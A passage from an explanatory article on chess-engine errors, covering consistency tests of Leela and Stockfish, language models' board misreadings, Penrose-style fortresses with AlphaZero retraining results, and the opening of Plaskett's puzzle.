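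The evaluations often disagree slightly but very rarely by a large amount. The engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after the recommended move in about 120 of the 400,000 master positions. Such changes were more frequent on random boards, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 positions. A difference above 1.0 is especially serious because the scale runs only from −1 to +1, so the two evaluations must favour different players.

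Leela did best on colour mirroring, but that test was probably easy. AlphaZero-style programs encode the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for a colour-mirrored position as for the original. This encoding does not help when the board is rotated by 90 degrees.

### From scores to winning chances, and the move Re8

A score of 0.2 can describe a nearly drawn game with a slight edge or a wild one that either player may win. Leela therefore also estimates the probability d of a draw. The score q is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and the chances of winning, drawing and losing add up to 1. Adding the two equations and halving gives

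$$p(\text{win}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d)$$

With q = 0.2 and d = 0.6, the player wins 30% of the time and loses 10%. With the same q and no draws, the player wins 60% and loses 40%.

Rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated winning chances of the player to move by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended Re8 (rook to e8) for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

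By the formula, a winning chance of 68% means that q − d = 0.36, so Black's score was between 0.36 and 0.68, the value if Black could not lose. Afterwards q = d − 1, which could be anything from 0, a certain draw, to −1, a certain loss. The percentages alone don't show where in that range the score fell, but Re8 gives White the opportunity for a mating attack, which points towards a loss. The first search divided its 400 visits among all of Black's options, while the second used all 400 on White's replies to Re8, which is probably why only the second detected the danger.

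When an evaluation collapses like this, one of the two evaluations must have been badly wrong, but the recommended move was not necessarily a mistake. If Black's position was already lost and the first search missed it, the evaluation would have collapsed after the best move too. Showing that Re8 was a blunder requires examining White's attack and establishing that Black could have avoided it. Even then, Black loses only if White finds the attack.

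The other checks are less directly related to the result of a game. A forced move can't be a mistake, however badly the engine evaluates it, and an engine that scores a rotated board differently may still choose a good move on both boards. Some serious errors also pass every check. In a fortress, the weaker side draws because the stronger side can't break in. An engine that wrongly evaluates a fortress as winning for the stronger side can make the same error on the mirrored board and after each recommended move.

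### Breeding bad positions

Random sampling is a slow way to find failures that occur once in several thousand positions. For the pawnless boards, Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of boards and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. A board's fitness is the difference between Leela's evaluations of it before and after a turn of 180 degrees. The algorithm works as follows:

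1. It generates 1,000 random boards and calculates their fitness.
2. It selects parents by tournaments, in which the fittest boards of a random sample (10% of the population) win.
3. It pairs the parents and swaps pieces between them. If both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the knights and bishops may change places. Black and White therefore always have the same pieces.
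4. It makes one random change to each board. It may rotate or flip the board, move a piece to another empty square, play a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it is, or replace one type of piece with another for both players.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 generations, then starts again with 1,000 new boards, until it has analysed 50,000 positions.

The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, not access to its network's internals. The table compares three runs with a random search of 50,000 boards, all at 1,600 visits. The figures are percentages of boards.

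| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | < 0.01 |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |

Random search found about five boards with a disagreement above 0.75, while the three genetic runs found roughly 45, 100 and 40. Fluri and colleagues describe the gain as up to ninefold, which fits the first run, but the second found about twice as many as the first. The second run also found a disagreement above 1.0, which random search never did at this number of visits.

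The genetic search found fewer disagreements above 0.05 than the random search, and about as many above 0.1. It selects for large failures rather than small ones. It also tested only the 180-degree rotation, so if the random search counted all seven transformations, as in the main experiment, the random search had more chances to find a small difference.

The hundred large failures in the second run probably do not represent a hundred separate weaknesses, because boards in a late generation share ancestors and many may differ only in the square of one piece. The boards are also artificial, since eight pieces scattered over an otherwise empty board are not typical of a game. The same search could in principle start from master positions and use the recommended-move check as its fitness measure. That would come closer to finding realistic blunders if the alterations kept the positions plausible.

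### More visits

To measure the effect of search, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check on human games, varying the number of visits from 1 (no search) to 3,200. The table's columns show the number of visits, and its rows show the size of the disagreement. The figures are again percentages of positions.

| Difference | 1 visit | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
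| > 0.05 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 26.8 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| > 0.1 | 32.9 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| > 0.25 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| > 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| > 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| > 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The first hundred visits reduce disagreements above 0.5 by a factor of about 45, and increasing the number to 400 only about halves the remainder. From 100 visits on, disagreements fall roughly as a power of the number of visits. Between 400 and 3,200 visits, an eightfold increase, they fall by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the disagreement threshold. If the trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take about 13 times as many visits at the threshold with the fastest decline and nearly 80 times as many at the one with the slowest.

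Fluri and colleagues stress how slow this is. For finding blunders, though, the large disagreements matter more, and they nearly disappear with enough visits. At 1,600 visits, no recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.75, and fewer than one in 10,000 changed it by more than 0.5. The Re8 blunder occurred at 400 visits, so it is good evidence that Leela can fail in a master game after a short search, but little evidence of how it would play after a search ten times as long.

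### Stockfish with two kinds of evaluation

Fluri and colleagues ran the same four checks on Stockfish 15.1. That version could evaluate positions with either a small, fast neural network or an older formula handwritten by chess experts. To make the comparison with Leela fair, they adjusted the number of positions Stockfish searched until it scored about 50% against Leela with 400 visits in a match of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions with the network and about 4.1 million with the handwritten formula, although the paper also gives the figure for the formula as 1.4 million.

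These searches are short. At the speed Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, Stockfish would search 81,000 positions in about a thousandth of a second.

Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A 400-centipawn change can turn a likely win into a likely loss (+200 to −200) or leave it a likely win (+200 to +600). Fluri and colleagues therefore used Stockfish's built-in conversion from centipawns to chances of winning, drawing and losing, and turned those chances into scores from −1 to +1.

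Stockfish's failure rates can't be compared directly with Leela's. Leela gives a score of exactly +1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish gives a 100% chance of winning as soon as its advantage is large enough. Stockfish's scores are therefore more extreme, so similar disagreements produce larger differences in score. The network version of Stockfish gave scores that differed by more than 0.5 on 1.8% of the pawnless boards, against 0.09% for Leela, but this doesn't mean that it was 20 times less consistent.

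The two versions of Stockfish can be compared with each other. The table gives the percentage of positions with a difference above 0.5.

| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Handwritten, 4.1 million | Handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Colour mirroring | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Forced moves | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Board transformations | 1.8 | 0.4 | 6.9 |

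The older, handwritten evaluation looks clearly more consistent than the network when both play at equal strength, but it has to search about 50 times as many positions to reach that strength. When Fluri and colleagues limited it to 81,000 positions, its advantage disappeared, and it became much less consistent than the network on pawnless boards. They call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. The question is now mostly historical, since Stockfish dropped the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1.

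### A dispute about whether these are faults

Software researchers had been testing chess programs in a similar way. Early work, such as *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game* (Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui, 2020), had the more basic aim of catching programs that play illegal moves. In 2023, *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Méndez and colleagues, applied the method to Stockfish's evaluations of more than 40,000 positions. The researchers used reflections, colour mirroring and recommended moves, along with a rule that replacing a piece with a better one should never make its owner's position worse. (This last rule has rare exceptions, because a queen may stalemate an opponent where a rook would not.) They found violations of every rule and concluded that Stockfish had many faults.

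Their test allows for small differences. Evaluations x and y of two equivalent positions, adjusted for colour, violate a rule only if

$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|} > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |x-y| > \varepsilon$$

With the typical settings δ = 0.25 and ε = 25 centipawns, a pair of scores of 1,000 and 1,100 passes, because both mean an overwhelming advantage, but a pair of 50 and 150 fails.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study and got very similar results. Even with loose settings of δ = 0.5 and ε = 100, about 10% of colour-mirrored pairs failed. But they doubted that the test conditions reflected how people use Stockfish. The original study had searched to a depth of only 10 half-moves, and many of its positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate problems. The four titled players they interviewed, two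 of them grandmasters, all considered depth 10 too shallow for any purpose, and one treated 30 as the minimum for serious preparation.

Deeper search did not remove the violations on the original positions, although Martin and colleagues had expected it to. At depths 15 and 20, colour-mirroring violations rose by about 7 percentage points on average, while those for reflections fell slightly. But they found few violations for left-right reflections when they combined depth 20 with 21,000 positions from real games on the online chess site Lichess, played by everyone from amateurs to grandmasters. An average of 3.4% of these reflections failed across the various settings, and almost none did when the test allowed a difference of more than 30 centipawns.

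The remaining violations tend to come and go as the search deepens. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave White a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns, but in the colour-mirrored position it gave Black a decisive advantage of 2.17. The two evaluations agreed, within the typical settings, at depths 12 to 19, and again at 21 and from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues also ran 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each without a depth limit, and the violations eventually disappeared in every pair.

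They traced the main cause to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The program lists legal moves in a fixed order that depends on the squares, so the list for a reflected board is not the reflection of the original list. A different order can change the evaluation because Stockfish's rules of thumb for cutting lines short depend on what it has already searched. In pure alpha-beta search, the order would affect only the speed, not the resulting value.

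To test this, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish so that it listed the moves on both boards in corresponding order. At depth 10, this eliminated 95% of the colour-mirroring differences on random positions and 64% on Lichess positions. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5%, but about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. Many of the largest differences came from positions where Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board but not yet on the other. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. About 0.2% of the Lichess positions had differences that the researchers could neither explain nor dismiss as negligible. Most of these positions were apparently already very one-sided.

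Martin and colleagues call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", which seems right as a description of Stockfish's code, since forcing a symmetrical order would slow the engine without making it play better. But one of the two evaluations in the Carlsen position was still wrong by at least 0.75 pawns. The study also shows that a disagreement at one depth may vanish one half-move deeper, so a finding should persist across several depths before it counts as a weakness of the engine. By that standard, symmetry checks have found little evidence of weakness in Stockfish on realistic positions. The 15-minute test shows only that Stockfish's two evaluations of those positions ended up close together, not that they were correct.

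Leela's failures need at least one other explanation. Its evaluations are least consistent at one visit, when there is no search for the order of moves to affect, so those errors come from the network.

### Language models

Language models fail the same tests far more often, partly because they misread the board. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, positions written as lines of text and asked for evaluations in centipawns. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees and compared each model's evaluations of the original and rotated versions. Even for the most consistent model, the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (about the value of a knight) in only 10.6% of the pairs. The models declined to evaluate a rotated position 1,367 times, nearly always because they judged it illegal, and 818 of these answers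 reported an extra king that wasn't there.

Colour mirroring was easier, and between 32% and 77% of pairs were consistent. In one position where Black was clearly winning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave −450 from White's point of view. It incorrectly gave −450 again when the colours were exchanged and White was winning.

The rotation result is partly due to the unusual positions, which Hu and colleagues made by playing random moves and then deleting the pawns. Five of the six models also answered without writing out their reasoning first, and all six date from 2025. Models trained specifically on chess positions do better. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), mirroring puzzles left to right lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

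## Chess fortresses and Penrose positions

Consistency checks tend to miss fortresses, but chess players know many from endgame books and grandmaster games, and composers have built more. In a fortress, the stronger side is usually far ahead in material but can't break in. A person can sometimes see this at a glance, and in the best-known example the proof takes only a few sentences.

### The Penrose position

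The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed this puzzle in 2017, hoping to learn what is special about the human brain. Capital letters represent White's pieces, lowercase letters represent Black's, and White is to move.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
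1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, worth 33 points. White has four pawns.

Most of Black's pieces and pawns cannot move. Black's own pieces and pawns block the queen and the rooks in every direction. White pawns block three of Black's pawns, and Black's own king and rook block the other two. The only square the king could move to is b7, which the white pawn on c6 guards.

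That leaves Black's three bishops, which all stand on dark squares and can only move to other dark squares. White's king and pawns all stand on light squares, where the bishops cannot attack them. The king can step diagonally to d1, f1, d3 or f3, which are also light, and keep moving diagonally for the rest of the game. Black can't give check, capture anything or take away the king's last safe move. After 50 such moves by each side, White claims a draw.

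White's three other legal moves all lose. Two of them open a gap through which Black's other pieces escape, but they are tempting for a player who is 29 points behind because each captures a rook with a pawn. The third pushes the c6 pawn, which then no longer guards b7. An engine that rates all seven moves as lost has no good reason to avoid these three, so here a wrong evaluation can easily lead to a wrong move.

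### Why material and search mislead

A queen is worth nine points on average because it can reach much of the board in most positions, but the queen on a5 can't reach anything. An engine that adds up piece values still counts it as nine points, and a network trained on self-play has learned from games in which the side with an extra queen nearly always won.

Search often corrects errors of this kind, but here the correction is very far away. If the fifty-move count starts at zero, the draw comes after 100 half-moves. With Black to move in the diagram, the bishops have 19 moves between them, and White has four safe king moves. If those numbers stayed the same, ten moves by each side would give

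$$(4 \times 19)^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{18}$$

sequences. At the end of every one of them Black is still 29 points ahead, and nothing in the score warns of a draw. Repeating a position also draws, but Black can put that off by moving the bishops to new squares.

The human proof is short because it does not involve sequences of moves. White's king has at most 25 squares available as long as it stays on light squares, and there are 2,600 ways to place three bishops on the 26 free dark squares. That makes at most 65,000 arrangements for each side to move, and Black cannot capture anything or give check in any of them. A small purpose-built program could go through them all very quickly, but general chess engines do not work this way.

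### Evaluations that stop rising

In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) proposed a way to recognise fortresses using an ordinary engine. They reasoned that the evaluation of a won position should rise as the engine searches deeper, because the search gets closer to the win, whereas the evaluation of a fortress should stay high but stop rising.

Guid and Bratko first tested Rybka 2.1c, a leading engine of 2006, on the ending of king and rook against a lone king, which is an easy win. When Rybka searched four or more half-moves ahead, it gave every winning position the same score of 4.92, so its scores did not show which positions were closer to checkmate. Guid and Bratko started 100 games from positions where perfect play forces mate in 16 moves. Searching ten half-moves ahead, Rybka failed to win 19 of them within the fifty-move limit. When it searched only two half-moves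 ahead, its scores did vary, and it won every game.

Guid and Bratko's main fortress example comes from a game in which the grandmaster László Hazai, in a lost position, offered his queen to Arshak Petrosian. If White's knight took the queen on b6, a black pawn would recapture. White would then have a queen against a bishop, but Black could close the last gap by advancing the h-pawn, leaving White's queen no way in. Petrosian took the queen, as did all the leading engines that Guid and Bratko tried. The endgame expert Mark Dvoretsky showed that White could have won by leaving the queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to win the pawn on a5.

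In the closed position, Rybka's evaluation of White's advantage stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Guid and Bratko found similarly flat evaluations in 12 positions that Dvoretsky's endgame manual lists as fortresses, using both a newer Rybka and another top engine, Houdini 1.5a. Houdini's scores varied a little, but much less than expected in a won position. In an elementary fortress from the same book, Rybka's five best moves had nearly the same score at depths of nine half-moves or more, so the scores didn't favor any particular plan.

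A flat evaluation is a useful warning of a fortress, but it isn't proof. Guid and Bratko give another of Dvoretsky's positions as a counterexample. The scores of the top moves stay flat to depth 20, yet White can win by pushing a pawn to g4 and giving up two of the three remaining white pawns. With normal settings, Rybka did not recommend this plan even at depth 30. It found the plan at depth 17 when Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, which takes much longer. They suggest that when the scores go flat, the user should have the engine examine all the moves and look for one whose score is rising, even if that score is still low.

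The experiment can't show how often the method raises false alarms, because all 12 positions were known fortresses. The method also needs an evaluation that can still rise. AlphaZero's value output can't exceed +1, so in a position already rated a near-certain win, the value would stay almost flat whether or not there was a fortress.

### Adding and removing pieces

There is no simple test for whether a position is a fortress. Hedinn Steingrimsson, a chess grandmaster who was studying how Leela handles fortresses, asked other engine enthusiasts in a 2021 forum post, *Formal definition of fortresses*, whether a formal definition existed. He quoted an informal list of common features: the stronger side has no useful pawn breakthrough, any pawns it has are firmly blocked, and its king can't get in. These features are only guides, and Dvoretsky's position with the move to g4 shows how easy it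 is to misjudge one of them.

In a conference paper of the same year, Steingrimsson collected fortresses and changed them by adding or removing pieces. Some pieces are essential to the draw and others make no difference, so these changes test whether an engine understands why a position is drawn. Zahavy and colleagues report that even the best Leela network he tried failed to solve some positions with a million visits. Often it had barely searched the right move because of the low priors described earlier. The results improved when Steingrimsson considered several of Leela's top moves and guided it through the stages of a solution. In other cases, Leela found the right move but misevaluated the position.

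One puzzle that Zahavy and colleagues took from his work looks like an ordinary endgame. White's queen is on g8, deep in Black's position, and seems very dangerous. Black gives up a rook for a knight on h4, and after the white king recaptures, Black plays the bishop to d4. Black's king, knight and bishop now cover every square the queen can reach, so White would lose it by moving it. White is ahead in material but can't break through with the queen trapped.

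Zahavy and colleagues changed the Penrose position in the same way and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, weaker than the full program, evaluated the results. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw with one black bishop in place of three, but not with two. It was right again when they replaced the second bishop with three pawns, which have the same nominal value, but wrong when they added a fourth pawn. They suggest that engines misjudge such positions above some threshold of material. Mobility may also matter, because each extra bishop adds many moves for the search to examine. They give this explanation for some of their other variations.

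Stockfish also made the opposite mistake, evaluating a won position as a draw. In this variation on another of Penrose's positions, White has only a knight and some pawns against a knight and three bishops, but wins by walking the king to Black's loose pawns. A program that simply discounted large material advantages would not evaluate all of these positions correctly.

### The Penrose and Challenge sets

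Zahavy and colleagues assembled two sets of test positions from this material. The Penrose set has 53 positions: the two Penrose positions with their variations (29 in all), 18 blocked positions that the researchers composed, and six fortresses from earlier literature. An engine has to evaluate each position. The right answer is 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw or 1 for a win, and in the paper's main results an engine is correct if its evaluation after search is within 0.25 of that. The set therefore tests for wrong evaluations and provides little evidence about wrong moves. In one of the Penrose positions, for example, White has only two legal moves and both draw, so an engine can misjudge the position completely and still choose a correct move.

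The Challenge set has 15 puzzles in which the engine must find every move of the solution, including the reply to each defence. In many of them a player has to build a fortress, often by sacrificing a piece. The Petrosian–Hazai position is in both sets. For the Penrose set the engine has to recognise that White is winning, and for the Challenge set it has to find the winning moves.

According to the paper's solutions, 46 of the 53 Penrose positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would score 87%, much better than any engine in the study without special training. The low scores are still failures, since the engines could have answered "draw" and did not. But a high score on this set could come from a crude rule that treats blocked positions as draws.

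Some of the positions are much more realistic than others. The Penrose position could in principle arise in a game, though Black would first have to promote two pawns to bishops, which players hardly ever do. One of the blocked positions gives White 13 bishops and five pawns. No legal game can produce it, because White is missing only three pawns and so could have at most five bishops. But a club player could easily reach something like the endgame in which White has a bishop and three pawns against three pawns. The bishop moves on light squares and Black's pawns are safe on dark ones, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth between f8 and e7.

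Zahavy and colleagues say that humans can solve most of these puzzles, but they did not test this on people. The proof above makes their claim believable for the Penrose position. The claim is less convincing for the puzzles that require a hidden sacrifice, and in the Petrosian–Hazai position a grandmaster made the same mistake as the engines.

### Training on the puzzle positions

To find out why AlphaZero fails, Zahavy and colleagues trained new copies of it in what they call the fast configuration, which takes less than a day and produces a weaker player than the full training run. They hid the recent moves from the network in a fifth of its training examples because puzzles come without a move history. They tested the copies with a million search visits per position.

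AlphaZero trained by ordinary self-play failed on both sets. On the Penrose position itself, its policy output gave all legal moves about the same probability. Its value output predicted a win for White, but search changed the evaluation to a loss for White. On the position with two legal moves, search corrected the network's evaluation from a win to a draw.

In the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, Zahavy and colleagues then changed only the starting positions of the training games. Half the games started from the normal opening position and half from a random position in one of the two sets. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

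| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76 | 3.64 |
| Half of the games start from puzzles | 76.47 | 96.23 |
| Some start partway through a solution | 88.23 | 96.23 |
| More random choice of early moves | 94.11 | 96.23 |
| Some start with a fifty-move count already running | 94.11 | 100 |

The percentages do not quite match the stated sizes of the sets. The Challenge set percentages correspond to 2, 13, 15 and 16 out of 17, but the paper describes 15 puzzles. Similarly, 3.64% is 2 out of 55. The differences are too small to affect the result.

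The three additional changes help with exploration. A player who has to find several difficult moves in a row will seldom find them all by chance, so starting partway through gives it practice with the later moves. The change to the fifty-move count helps with draws in a similar way. In some of the games the count started at 20, 40, 60 or 80 half-moves out of 100. From 80, the draw is only 20 half-moves away, so search is much more likely to reach it. Once the network has learned to recognise the draw there, it can presumably help the search recognise it from lower counts.

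Zahavy and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had learned about fortresses in general or only about these particular positions. They trained it on 36 of the Penrose positions and tested it on the other 17, splitting the set in two different ways. When they split the set at random, most of the test positions had close relatives among the training positions, and AlphaZero got 88.24% right. When they held out the whole family of 17 positions based on the diagram above, it got only two right, or 11.76%.

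The second result is worse than AlphaZero would have achieved by always answering "draw", which would have scored 88.24% because 15 of the 17 positions in that family are draws. AlphaZero had just trained on 36 other positions, 31 of which were draws and many of which were blocked from one side of the board to the other, yet it had not learned the crude rule that such positions are usually drawn. The good result on the random split is less informative, because always answering "draw" would be expected to score about 87% there. The 96% on positions it had trained on does require more than this rule, since AlphaZero must have got at least five of the seven wins and losses right.

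The network design can therefore represent the correct evaluations, since only the training positions changed, but a few dozen examples evidently do not teach it a general idea of a fortress. The experiment varied neither the number of fortresses nor the kind of network, so it can't show whether thousands of different fortresses would teach that idea, or whether another kind of network would learn more from the same 36.

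Penrose has argued that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, and he hoped that puzzles like this would show it. Zahavy and colleagues reply that trial and error, a simple computational process, was enough to solve nearly all of them. This refutes the idea that no computer could evaluate these positions. But a person who understands the argument about light and dark squares can apply it immediately to a new position, which AlphaZero mostly could not do.

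### A diverse team, longer searches and Crystal

If engines fail because self-play covers too few positions, one remedy is to make self-play more varied, without training on puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of players within a single network, using an extra input to select the player. The full configuration has ten players and the fast one has five. Player 0 is trained only to win, while the others also receive a bonus for reaching positions their teammates don't.

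To calculate the bonus, let φ(s, a) record where the pieces stand after move a in position s, and let ψᵢ be the average of this record over all of player i's games. If j is the player whose average is closest to player i's, the bonus is

$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

The right-hand factor is large when the pieces are on squares where player i puts them more often than player j does. The left-hand factor is positive when the two players are closer than the chosen distance ℓ, which pushes them apart. It is zero at that distance and negative beyond it, which keeps players from becoming so eccentric that they play badly. The resulting players have different habits. For example, one tends to develop its bishop to g2, and another castles late.

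On a puzzle, each player runs its own search, and a fixed rule then chooses whose answer to use. To guard against overconfidence, the rule picks the answer of the player with the lowest evaluation among those close to the highest. The researchers also report how often at least one player was right, but nobody could achieve that rate in practice without already knowing the answers.

The next table compares the team with ordinary AlphaZero, two versions of Stockfish, and Crystal 4.1, a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis modified to solve difficult positions. Crystal has code for detecting fortresses and is slower to discard unpromising lines. In the short tests, the Stockfish programs had two minutes per move on 16 processor threads, while AlphaZero and the team used the fast configuration and a million visits. In the long tests, the Stockfish programs had 20 minutes, while AlphaZero and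 the team used the full configuration and 100 million visits. The Penrose threshold was 0.25 in all tests. The figures are percentages solved.

| Engine | Penrose, short | Penrose, long | Challenge, short | Challenge, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 46.7 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 | 56.6 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| AlphaZero | 40.9 | 45.3 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
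| Team, player 0 | 40.9 | 50.3 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
| Team, chosen player | 41.5 | 49.7 | 17.8 | 42.2 |
| Team, any player | 43.4 | 54.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |

AlphaZero scored 40.9% in the short Penrose test but started the training experiment at 3.64%, both in the fast configuration with a million visits. The paper does not explain the difference. A stricter threshold in the training experiment could explain it, since the researchers also scored some tests at 0.1, but the paper's description suggests that it used 0.25. The gain from training on the puzzles is large from either starting point, but it would be wrong to quote 3.64% as AlphaZero's success rate on fortresses.

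Search helps less here than it did with the inconsistent evaluations in the previous section. Ten times as much thinking time raised Stockfish 15's score on the Penrose set by 14 percentage points and Stockfish 8's by less than two. At 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 still misjudged more than 40% of the positions. Crystal scored almost as well after two minutes as Stockfish 15 did after 20, which suggests that its special code helps nearly as much on these positions as a tenfold increase in time. Crystal was still wrong on about 40% of them. By contrast, Stockfish 15 and Crystal both solved more than 99% of a set of hard tactical puzzles from the chess site Lichess in the long test.

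The evidence that diversity helps with fortresses is weak. In the long Penrose test, the team's chosen player was right about two more positions than AlphaZero, but the team ran ten searches and AlphaZero ran only one. The researchers could do only one training run in that configuration, so some of the difference may be luck. In the short Challenge test, the chosen player did worse than AlphaZero. The results are more encouraging when a position counts as solved if any player on the team solves it, and they include two Penrose positions that AlphaZero could not solve. A control on the Lichess puzzles suggests that diversity helps beyond providing more attempts, because a team of different players solved more puzzles than the best player did when it searched repeatedly with different random choices.

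The table is a poor guide to what Stockfish would score today, because Stockfish 15 dates from 2022 and the current version is Stockfish 19. Engine developers have little incentive to add fortress detection, even where they know how, because they mostly judge a change by whether the engine wins more games, and fortress detection takes time in every position but matters in very few.

### A fortress in a tournament game

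Most of the positions above came from composers or from books. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one from a game between the top engines Leela and Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, an online tournament. Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew the game. Stockfish evaluated one position from the fortress at +7 in its own favour after examining 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. According to Monroe and Chalmers, +3 corresponds to a winning chance of more than 99%.

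This is the most realistic of the fortress cases, and Stockfish searched more than 100,000 times as many positions as the 81,000 it examined in the consistency tests. Its evaluation of +7 was almost certainly wrong, because one of the strongest engines in the world made no progress in over 100 moves, although a drawn game can't prove that it had no win. If Leela's position really was lost before the fortress, Stockfish must have played at least one wrong move on the way into it. Such a mistake follows naturally from the wrong evaluation, because an engine that scores the fortress as a win has no reason to avoid it.

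Leela was using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Unlike AlphaZero's convolutional network, it can relate any two squares of the board directly. Monroe and Chalmers trained the 190-million-parameter network that played the game, and they analysed the position with a larger network of 243 million parameters. Without any search, the larger network gave a probability of 92.8% to Kg7, the only move that draws. It estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%, a win at 2.2% and a loss at 21.5%.

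Monroe and Chalmers also describe a game in which Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. The trap works only because White's own pawn on b2 shuts the rook in. They removed that pawn and ran the larger network again, much as Steingrimsson had done with his fortresses. The probability of the move to b4 fell from 37% to under 5%, and the estimated chance of winning fell from 40.3% to 17.1%, even though Black was now a pawn better off. The network had evidently learned that the pawn mattered because of where it stood. In the game, Stockfish did not evaluate its position as worse until several moves later, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions.

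Monroe and Chalmers argue from these cases that their network understands chess more as people do. The cases support this only modestly, because they are a few striking positions rather than a random sample. They also don't show whether the transformer design is responsible. The larger network learned from 500 million self-play games, and Monroe and Chalmers did not test the fortress on a convolutional network trained on the same games. Zahavy and colleagues changed the data and kept the network fixed, but nobody in these studies used fortresses to compare different networks trained on the same data.

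With the transformer network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), Leela also gained more than 100 Elo points over a version with a convolutional network of similar size. Leela engines with networks of this kind have won a knockout cup, beating Stockfish in the final, and two other large tournaments in which Stockfish took part. Fortresses are rare in whole games, however, so an engine could win all three tournaments and still misjudge many of the 53 Penrose positions.

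## Chess tactics that a network rejects

In a tactical position, unlike a fortress, where search fails because it keeps looking for a win that doesn't exist, a series of checks, captures and threats leads to a win. An engine that follows the series to the end will evaluate the position correctly. If the engine goes wrong, it has usually spent its search on other moves. With Leela, the cause can be a low prior for the first move or for a later one in the same line.

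### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created this puzzle in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players in the press room of a tournament in Brussels. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but the former world champion Mikhail Tal found the answer during a break in the park. In the original, Black can avoid checkmate, although White still wins. The diagram shows a corrected version with White to move. The letter k stands for a king and n for a knight.

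```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  n
7  .  .  .  P  .  .  .  k
6  n  .  .  K  .  .  .  p
5  .  .  p  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  b  .  .  .  .  N  .
3  .  .  p  .  p  .  P  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  B  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

If White immediately promotes the pawn on d7 to a queen, Black's knight goes to f7 and attacks the king and queen together. White must first check with the knight on f6 and then on h5, which brings Black's king to g6. The surprising third move is Bc2+, which leaves the knight on h5 for the king to take. White then promotes the pawn, and Black still plays the knight fork and wins the new queen.

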